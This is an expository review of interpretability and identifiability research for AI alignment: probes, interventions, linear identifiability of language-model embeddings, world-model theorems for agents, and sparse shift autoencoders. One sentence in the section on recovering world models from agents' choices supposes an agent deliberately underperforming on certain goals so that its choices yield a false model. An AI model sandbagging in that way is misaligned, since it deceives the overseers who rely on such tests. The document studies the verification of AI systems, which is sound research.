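# Does AI alignment need identifiable representations, or only ones verified by intervention?

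## The question and the terms it turns on

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most checks on an AI system test its behaviour, meaning the answers it gives and the actions it takes. Interpretability research instead studies what happens inside the neural network that produces the behaviour. A capable network may contain a model of the world, and many alignment plans depend on people being able to read it.

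Researchers disagree about what such a reading must satisfy before anyone relies on it. On the identifiability view, the evidence must single out one reading, expressed in terms people understand. On the verification view, people can trust a reading if it passes tests. These might check whether it predicts what the system does, whether changing the relevant part of the network changes the output as expected, or whether it matches competing readings on everything the task requires.

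The answer matters because many safety proposals start from a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, list several: checking that a plan is safe before an agent carries it out, exploring without doing damage, predicting how people will respond, and building notions such as deception and harm into an agent's decisions. People often cannot write the necessary model, since AI systems solve prediction problems in domains that humans cannot model. If the model has to be extracted from the AI system, any doubt about whether it was extracted correctly is also a doubt about the safety plan. An incorrectly extracted model that agrees with the correct one on all the tests so far could still make a dangerous plan look safe.

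### Activations, representations and readouts

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input or the world. A world model is internal structure that represents the states of an environment and how they change.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A network processes camera images of a living room, and its output drives the robot's motors. The room is very complicated, but the robot's position on a floor plan is a simple summary of it. The network contains that summary if some function turns its intermediate activations into the correct position on the plan. Such a function is a readout, a rule that turns activations into statements about what the network represents.

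The readout has to be simple, for instance linear, because a sufficiently powerful function could work out the robot's position from the raw camera picture, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. For the same reason, Li and colleagues ask whether an equally simple function could read the same information from the input. If so, the network did not learn the model, because the data already contained it. Their definition covers only the current state of the world. Richens and colleagues require more of a world model, which must give the probability of each next state given the current state and an action.

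Researchers usually look for a readout by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, and see how the output changes. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues studied a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

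Tests like these cover only the inputs that the researchers chose. Readouts tend to fail under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those on which the method was tested. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for the identifiability view, collects examples from the literature of probes losing accuracy on new kinds of input and of edits to a model's stored facts failing when someone paraphrases the question. The problem is especially serious for safety monitoring, because the situations people most want to monitor are often ones that nobody could test beforehand.

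### The two positions

The best argument for identifiability starts with algebra. Suppose an encoder r compresses an input x into a few coordinates and a decoder q rebuilds the input from them, so that q(r(x)) is close to x. For any invertible function a, we can build a new encoder that applies r and then the inverse of a, and a new decoder that applies a and then q. The two changes cancel, so the new pair rebuilds every input exactly as well as the old one. But if one of the old coordinates stood for speech and another for music, each new coordinate may blend the two. Joshi and colleagues point out that the label "speech" then rests on an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

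An identifiability result removes the arbitrariness by stating assumptions under which the coordinates are the same in every solution. On their account, the practical benefit is that engineers know which assumption to check before deployment and which failure to expect if it does not hold. Without such a result, success on a test leaves open other internal explanations that would have passed the same test but will later make different predictions from the favoured one.

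Defenders of verification can reply that people predict and control many things without a unique description of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) presents this pragmatic case alongside its alternatives and mentions classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions, so a physicist can compute an orbit with either. Similarly, if two readouts agree on everything relevant to a safety decision, choosing between them takes effort without improving the decision. The choice may also be impossible, since the constraints that would force a single answer might not hold in real networks. Methods without any guarantee of uniqueness are already useful. For example, researchers can make a language model refuse a request by adding a direction to its activations.

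Both sides can accept that several readings usually survive the available tests. Where they part is on whether the survivors differ anywhere that matters.

### Identifiability

The term "identifiable" comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data. In symbols, if P(x; θ) = P(x; θ′), then θ = θ′. Suppose the data come from a bell curve whose mean is a + b. Enough measurements will show that the sum is, say, 5, but no number of measurements can distinguish (a = 1, b = 4) from (a = 2, b = 3), because both produce the same distribution.

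Few interesting models pass this strict test, so theorists nearly always prove something weaker. *Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) gives a typical definition, in which P(x; θ) = P(x; θ′) implies θ ~ θ′, where "~" is a stated equivalence relation. The model is then identifiable "up to" that relation. An equivalence class is the set of candidates that we cannot tell apart using the available evidence. For example, independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals such as several voices in a room, recovers the voices up to their order and volume. That ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't matter which voice is listed first. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) cautions that such a result matters only when the class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

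How narrow it is varies a good deal. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, work with three widths:

- Up to signed permutation, only the order and the sign of the coordinates stay open, for example whether an object's horizontal position counts from left to right or from right to left.
- Up to rigid transformation, rotations stay open as well. Distances between points survive, but a single coordinate no longer has a fixed meaning.
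- Up to invertible linear transformation, stretching is also possible, and distances change too.

Linear identifiability, which some language models have under idealised conditions, belongs to the widest of these.

An equivalence class can still determine many properties of a representation. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives the exact rule for evidence from a network's input-output behaviour: behaviour fixes a property of the representation only if every admissible internal arrangement with that behaviour shares the property. In his counterexample, a network consists of a representation h(x) and a final stage that computes the output from it. The representation is then replaced with the pair (h(x), q(x)), where q(x) is any extra information, such as the background of a photograph, and the final stage ignores q(x). The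 output stays the same for every input, but a probe can now find the background in the representation. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a network encodes the background, unless a further assumption rules out the version with q(x) added.

### Uniqueness and human terms

The identifiability view requires a reading of the representations to be both unique and clear to humans. Its literature sometimes treats these as one requirement, although a reading can meet either without the other. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), for example, starts from the goal of representations that are "interpretable, modular, and controllable" and presents identifiability as the formal version of that goal.

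Méloux and colleagues give an example of explanations that are clear but not unique. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Then they enumerated every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings. Each labelling is easy to understand, but most of them conflict. When they repeated this with networks of different sizes, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. These are toy networks, and whether large language models behave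 the same way is an open question.

Some interpretations of a circuit differ without contradicting each other, as a city map and a street map do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit has many interpretations, including the trivial one, which is the circuit itself. Méloux and colleagues exclude this kind of difference by holding fixed both the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying it.

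A representation can be unique without being clear. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers whatever factors vary between them, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method recovers a blend of the two, which is unique but matches no ordinary concept. Nelson and colleagues make a related distinction between statistical identifiability, where every training run arrives at the same representation, and structural identifiability, where that representation also matches the true factors behind the data. Every run could arrive at the same representation, and that representation could still match nothing a person would recognise. Even the true factors might have no names, and people would then have to coin them.

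The two shortfalls cause different problems. An automatic alarm could perhaps use a unique quantity that nobody can put into words, but a human supervisor could not learn much from it. A readable account that is only one of hundreds of equally good ones is riskier for the supervisor, because the supervisor may believe it.

### Standards of verification

The verification view also covers several demands, the strictest of which is causal. A representation is intervention-verified if manipulating it changes the output as the proposed interpretation predicts. Li and colleagues allow the prediction to concern just one aspect of the output. The sentiment neuron meets this definition because it controls whether the text is positive or negative, even though it does not generally determine the next character. Interchange interventions, which swap activations between two inputs and compare the result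 with a proposed algorithm, make such tests more systematic.

A behavioural standard requires only that the readout predict what the system will do, or that a tool built on it succeed at something useful, whatever the mechanism. Advocates of "pragmatic" interpretability favour this approach over more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

Under task-relative equivalence, two readouts are equivalent if they give the same answer to every question involved in a given task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classification can still work after any invertible linear remixing of the representation plus a shift, because a straight boundary between the two answers stays straight. Editing one stored fact, however, requires the individual elements of the representation.

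A readout can meet one of these standards and fail another. In Sevetlidis's padded representation, a probe easily reads the extra entry, but changing that entry does not affect the output. Conversely, pushing on a direction in activation space may steer behaviour even if the network's normal computation does not use that direction. Task-relative equivalence compares readouts only with one another, so two readouts can be equivalent and both wrong, and separate evidence is needed to connect them to the network.

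Published claims often blur these differences. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper describes a probing result with a verb such as "encodes", which many readers take as a causal claim.

### Why a guaranteed model may still be unreadable

Some of control theory's best-known results appear to guarantee that there is a model to find, but the proof of one of them, the good regulator theorem, shows less than its slogan suggests. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the theorem in 1970 under the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observe in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*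 that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. Richens and colleagues read it as showing only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator follows a deterministic policy, which could consist of the same action in every state.

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham formulated for linear systems in 1976, is a more careful result. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, spell out the assumptions behind a later, more general version. In this version, an environment disturbs a machine, and a controller has to bring the machine to a target condition. The assumptions are that the whole system eventually reaches the target and stays there, that the controller then runs without feedback, and that each state of the environment then corresponds to exactly one state of the whole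 system. Under these assumptions, the controller's states form a simplified copy of the environment's, and the copy evolves in step with the original. Baltieri and colleagues find the third assumption hard to justify, and a controller that has to keep correcting for noise violates the second. They also stress that the "model" is a map that an outside analyst draws between two systems, and that it need not correspond to any separate mechanism inside the controller.

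Virgo and colleagues prove a version that needs almost no assumptions. In their setup, an agent has internal states x and its environment has states y. R is a set of pairs (x, y) that lies within the desired conditions and that the combined system never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to R. These attributed beliefs update consistently as new sensor readings arrive, so every successful regulator has a model in this sense. The result is general enough to include even a doorstop, whose single "belief" never changes. The observer can usually choose among many such sets R, and each yields different beliefs.

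Newer theorems rule out the doorstop by requiring more competence. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that classical results show only that an agent can act optimally by keeping track of predictions, and proves that an agent must do so if it has low average regret (a small shortfall from the best possible performance) on suitable families of tasks. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query an agent competent at a wide range of multi-step goals can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices. This improves on the 1970 result because the recovered model predicts what the environment will do. It leaves open whether the agent uses the model for planning, and it does not locate the model in the activations. The procedure also requires the investigator to start with a list of possible states, pose goals in terms of those states, and watch which goal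 the agent pursues. Because the investigator supplies the states, the theorem cannot show that the network's own representation is organized around them.

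## What a model's behaviour reveals about its world model

Investigators often have only a system's behaviour to go on, because the developer keeps the activations private or because nobody can yet interpret them. How much they can learn depends on what the system outputs. A language model or an image classifier gives a probability for every possible answer, which tightly constrains one layer of the network. An agent gives only its choices, but investigators can still use these to learn how its environment works.

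### Models with identical outputs

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In its last step it turns the text x into a list of numbers f(x), called the embedding, and compares this with a list g(y), called the unembedding, that it stores for each token y. The probability of y is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

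where the sum runs over all tokens y′ and the dot product f·g multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Many image classifiers end in the same way, with labels in place of tokens.

The output depends on the embeddings f(x) and unembeddings g(y) only through their dot products. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with the inverse transpose of A times g(y) preserves these dot products, so the output stays the same. For example, let f = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1), whose dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. The matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds the second coordinate to the first, so f becomes (3, 2). Its inverse transpose subtracts the first coordinate from the second, so g becomes (3, −2). The new dot product is 9 − 4 = 5.

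Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under a mild condition, this is the only freedom the embeddings have. Their proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

Suppose another model, with embeddings f′ and unembeddings g′, has exactly the same outputs. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides must match. If an embedding has M coordinates, we can keep y₀ fixed and use M different tokens as y₁, which gives M linear equations. We can write them together as Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between unembeddings. If L is invertible, then f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A does not depend on the text x, so the same linear map relates the two models' embeddings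 for every text, a property called linear identifiability.

The mild condition, called diversity, requires the differences between unembeddings to span the whole embedding space, and the embeddings to span it as well. A model whose embeddings have M coordinates therefore needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand coordinates, but a classifier with ten labels and hundreds of coordinates has too few.

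A linear probe can recover the same information despite the remaining ambiguity, but angles and distances can change. The matrix in the example leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so two perpendicular directions end up 45 degrees apart. Using the angle between two concepts' directions to judge how closely a network associates them therefore means relying on a quantity that the outputs do not determine.

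The theorem covers only the final embedding. Two networks could compute the same f(x) by entirely different routes, and most of what safety researchers would like to read probably happens along the way. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much closer to being linearly related than the three earlier layers they examined. A comparable theorem for earlier layers is still an open problem, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

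### Properties that all equivalent models share

If diversity fails, part of the embedding has no effect on the output. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, but every unembedding has the same third coordinate. The third coordinate of f(x) then changes every token's score by the same amount and cancels out of the probabilities, so it can vary with the text in any way. Sevetlidis's padded representation also has a part that doesn't affect the output.

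Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) showed what remains fixed in this case in *All or None*. They project the embeddings and unembeddings onto the subspaces that contribute to the dot product, and prove that two models have the same outputs exactly when an invertible linear map connects these projections. Unlike the 2020 result, their theorem also applies to models whose embeddings have different dimensions.

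Marconato and colleagues then asked which of the linear patterns that researchers often find in language models must appear in every model with the same outputs. One such pattern involves appending a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", to a text s. In some models, the part of the new embedding that decides between "yes" and "no" is a linear function of the embedding of s alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the embedding of s can then predict the model's answer before anyone asks the question. They prove that if this pattern lies within the subspaces that affect the output, either all models with those outputs have it or none do.

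This strengthens the case for probing, since such a probe cannot be an accident of one training run. But the probe predicts the answer the model would give. If that answer is false, the theorem guarantees a linear readout of it but does not establish whether the true answer is also present.

Other patterns have weaker guarantees. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Equivalent models must share this parallelism only within the subspace that affects the output. Outside it, the steps need not be parallel, yet researchers regularly see parallel steps in plots of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that the architecture or training method favours some of the equivalent models over others. If the second explanation is right, real networks are more alike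 than their outputs require, and theorems about outputs alone can't explain why.

### Models with nearly identical outputs

All of these results assume that two models have exactly the same outputs, which separately trained networks never do. The usual measure of how much their outputs differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of one of them. It is zero only if the models agree completely. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related.

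Their construction permutes the labels. Suppose a classifier has four labels and two-dimensional embeddings. Its unembeddings point east for "cat", north for "dog", west for "truck" and south for "ship", and the embedding of each picture points in the direction of its label. A second classifier swaps the directions for "dog" and "truck", in both the unembeddings and the embeddings of the pictures. The embeddings of cats and trucks point in opposite directions in the first classifier but are at right angles in the second. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn one set of embeddings into the other.

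But the outputs barely differ. If the embeddings have length 1 and the unembeddings length 3, both classifiers give the correct label a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. If the unembeddings have length 10, the correct label gets 0.9999 and the divergence falls to 0.0005. The classifiers still disagree about which wrong label is least likely for a cat, but the wrong labels now have so little probability that this disagreement barely affects the divergence. In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the unembeddings from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two sets of embeddings after the best linear alignment stayed near 0.001 throughout. It would be 1 if they were linearly related.

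Training pushes classifiers towards this situation because it rewards them for putting nearly all the probability on the correct label. To see whether permutations arise in practice, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the aligned correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical, even though they illustrate the permutation. Two dimensions are also very few for ten categories, and larger networks may differ less. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings.

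Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between outputs that, when small, guarantees similar embeddings. It compares log-probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, and takes the worst case over the labels, so a disagreement about a very unlikely label counts as much as one about a likely label. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished. If the distance is at most ε, the embeddings differ by at most 2Mε on a dissimilarity measure that is 0 when they match.

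The guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. In practice, then, determining the geometry of the final layer would require knowing the relative probabilities of answers the model almost never gives. Someone who sees only the model's text, or its few most likely tokens, does not have those probabilities.

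### A world model from an agent's choices

Investigators can study an agent's world model by testing its choices in an environment instead of examining its activations. The procedure of Richens and colleagues is like offering a gambler pairs of bets to learn what odds they believe in. To find the probability p that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, we give the agent a goal that involves going to s and taking action a 100 times, and let it choose between two bets. It wins the low bet if s′ follows at most r times, and the high bet if s′ follows more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them.

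When r is 0, a competent agent takes the high bet unless s′ is very unlikely, and when r is 100 it takes the low bet. It should switch from high to low when r reaches the median number of successes, which is 30 if p is 0.3. An investigator who sees the agent switch at r = 30 can therefore infer that p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete table of transition probabilities.

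Real agents make mistakes, so the switch may come slightly early or late. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The estimate p̂ then satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that do not change over time.

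The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If p is 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 is about 0.0045, which is over four times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon need not learn such transitions at all. This gap matters for safety because an unlikely outcome may be what makes a plan dangerous. They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal even if its choices reveal none of the probabilities.

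In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random and that see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can keep its failure rate on these goals to one half or less by tossing a coin between the low and the high bet. It wins half the time, and the best possible agent wins at most every time. Cifuentes also proved a version that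 needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives, and has an error that shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

In all these versions, the table describes the environment, not the agent's internal code, so two equally competent agents with nothing in common inside would yield the same table. Richens and colleagues point out that the table may also understate what an agent knows, for instance if the agent has an accurate model but plans badly. To recover the agent's own beliefs, they assume that its choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, even if that model is wrong, instead of assuming that it succeeds in the real environment. An agent that deliberately did badly on certain goals would violate both assumptions, and its choices could produce a false table.

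### Good predictions from an incoherent map

These theorems apply to agents that are competent at many goals. A network trained on one prediction task can do very well with much less of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example based on Connect-4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full. Predictions that were exactly right in every position would determine all the rules of the game, but a model can be right in almost every position without having learned any of them.

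Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They use "compression" for a model's success at recognising that two histories leading to the same state allow the same continuations. They use "distinction" for its success at recognising that histories leading to different states allow different continuations at some point.

They applied both tests to transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

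| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

All three networks do well on the usual tests of whether a model has learned the map of Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But it treated two ways of reaching the same state alike only a tenth of the time. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct routes with random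 errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with other legal turns and let it continue. For the shortest-route network, replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. Testing only ordinary journeys would not have revealed this problem.

The random-walk network failed half of the compression tests, yet 97% of its routes were valid even when the researchers replaced half its turns. Part of the reason may be that the compression test counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, while the detour test uses only the most likely turn. An incoherent map is therefore a reason to look for failures, but it does not show that the network will fail at a given task.

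### What a network carries over to new tasks

A network might also contain a coherent world model that its usual task does not bring out. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for one by giving a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and examining how it generalises. For example, if the network has learned the true states of a game, it should treat two move sequences alike in the new task when they lead to the same board.

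Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and to the inverse square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended on a single mass and left out distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

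Results from the board game Othello suggest that networks learn to group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to report the board after a sequence of moves, the reported board was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing boards that allow the same ones, so behaviour on that task leaves those boards in one equivalence class. Networks trained on Othello also tended to treat such boards alike in new tasks, where the difference mattered.

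A simpler cause, the way the coordinates were encoded, partly explains the planetary result. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) noticed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. A linear readout recovered the coordinates from the trained network's token embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from accumulating.

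What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force better (0.999) than the orbit's dimensions. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and the two-position network Newtonian because it seems to calculate the next position from the force.

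Probes don't show whether either network uses these quantities, but the contrast suggests that the same planetary data can produce two different world models, depending on a design decision. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data. On orbits like those in training, the networks given more positions predicted better, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian network.

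## Extra assumptions that make internal features unique

Models with the same outputs have final-layer embeddings that match only up to an invertible linear map, so a single coordinate may blend several concepts. This matters to anyone who wants to change one concept at a time. If a model's two coordinates store the sum and the difference of sentiment and topic, raising only the first by 1 raises sentiment and topic by 0.5 each.

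*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) works this out for any number of concepts. If a method recovers concepts only up to a linear map, moving along any direction it finds may change every concept. Labelled pairs of texts that differ in only one concept could be used to separate them, but each concept would need its own pairs. The alternative is to make an assumption about how the data arose that leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

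### Why independence is not enough

Assuming that the factors behind the data are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, is not always enough to identify them uniquely. If two independent factors follow bell curves with the same spread, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that other distributions remove this ambiguity when the factors mix linearly. For instance, two factors spread evenly between fixed limits fill a square, whose corners show its rotation. This is why independent component analysis can separate voices in a room.

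The solution fails when the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing can be any function, infinitely many sets of independent factors fit the data. One way to construct such a set works for any two measurements. With height and weight, for example, it replaces each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly at every height, so it is independent of height. Weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight are independent for the same reason, so independence gives no reason to prefer either pair.

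*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor. The paper proved that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on all the old ones.

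The proof uses the round cloud again. Suppose a picture has two independent factors, an object's position and its brightness, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We convert each to a score on a bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1. We then replace the two scores a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which leaves the cloud of scores unchanged, and convert the results back to values between 0 and 1. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread. But position 0.5 and brightness 0.84 have become 0.76 and 0.24, and if the object moves to position 0.84, they become 0.92 and 0.50, so moving the object changes both new factors. A program that takes the new factors and undoes these steps before drawing produces exactly the same pictures, so no method that uses only the pictures can determine which factors are the original ones.

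The theorem covers methods that must work for arbitrary data, but real data might have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore also tested six popular methods, training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, with 50 random seeds for each setting. (A seed determines a network's random starting weights.) The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

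They also could not find the good runs without labels. Settings that worked best on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59% of the time. The images were mostly synthetic and had few factors, which should have made the task easier than with natural data.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Three kinds of extra information can distinguish the original factors from other candidates. The first is an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside the data, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Suppose independent factors a and b both have variance 1 in the morning, but b has variance 4 in the afternoon. The rotated factors (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are uncorrelated in the morning, but in the afternoon their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Only the original factors are independent at both times. With enough suitably different labels, this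 approach can identify factors even after nonlinear mixing.

Another option is to change the causes of the data. Causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover these causes from observations, often relies on this. If a photographer moves only the lamp between two pictures, a representation that mixes the lamp's position with the camera's will change in two coordinates instead of one. These interventions act on the scene that produces the data, not on a network's activations. According to the position paper by Joshi and colleagues, methods in this field typically need data from several such interventions to recover both the causes and how they affect one another. Researchers can collect such data in a laboratory or a simulator, but they can't go back and change the causes of the text a language model was trained on.

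The third assumption, sparsity of change, is less demanding. Two related observations must differ in only some of their factors, but no one needs to know which ones. This suits language well, since any two texts form a pair.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues use sparsity of change to find concepts in a language model's activations. For example, a description of a pretty pink round matte frame and one of an ugly grey round metallic frame differ in three respects and agree in two. Their method, the sparse shift autoencoder, works on the difference between the two texts' embeddings.

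It assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, so that an embedding is z = Ac, where c lists the strengths of all concepts and A is an unknown matrix. Subtracting the embeddings of two paired texts gives δz = Aδc, and everything the texts share cancels. A language model may well encode more concepts than its embedding has coordinates, in which case no linear method could recover them all. But the differences involve only the concepts that vary across the pairs, and it is enough if these don't outnumber the coordinates.

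An encoder r then compresses each difference into a short list of numbers, and a decoder q rebuilds the difference from the list. Training solves

minimise E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖² subject to E‖r(δz)‖₀ ≤ β,

where E is the average over pairs, ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero, and β is a budget for how many concepts may change in an average pair.

Without the budget, perfect reconstruction determines the concepts only up to an invertible linear map, provided the changes in the data point in enough different directions. The budget removes the remaining ambiguity, except for order and scale, because blending concepts adds non-zero entries to the lists. Suppose only sentiment changes in one pair, by 1, and only topic changes in another, also by 1. In a third pair, sentiment changes by 2 and topic by 1. The true lists are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), with four non-zero entries in total. If the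 encoder used the sum and the difference instead, the lists would be (1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 1), with six. Joshi and colleagues prove, relying on an earlier argument by Sébastien Lachapelle and others, that any invertible linear map that does more than reorder and rescale the concepts produces lists that exceed the budget on average. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to activations to shift behaviour) for a single concept.

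The theorem requires β to equal the true average number of changes, and the encoder to have exactly one coordinate for each varying concept. Nobody knows either number for real text. In practice, the researchers limited the sum of absolute values instead of the count, chose the β that gave the most similar results across seeds, and made the encoder as wide as the embedding.

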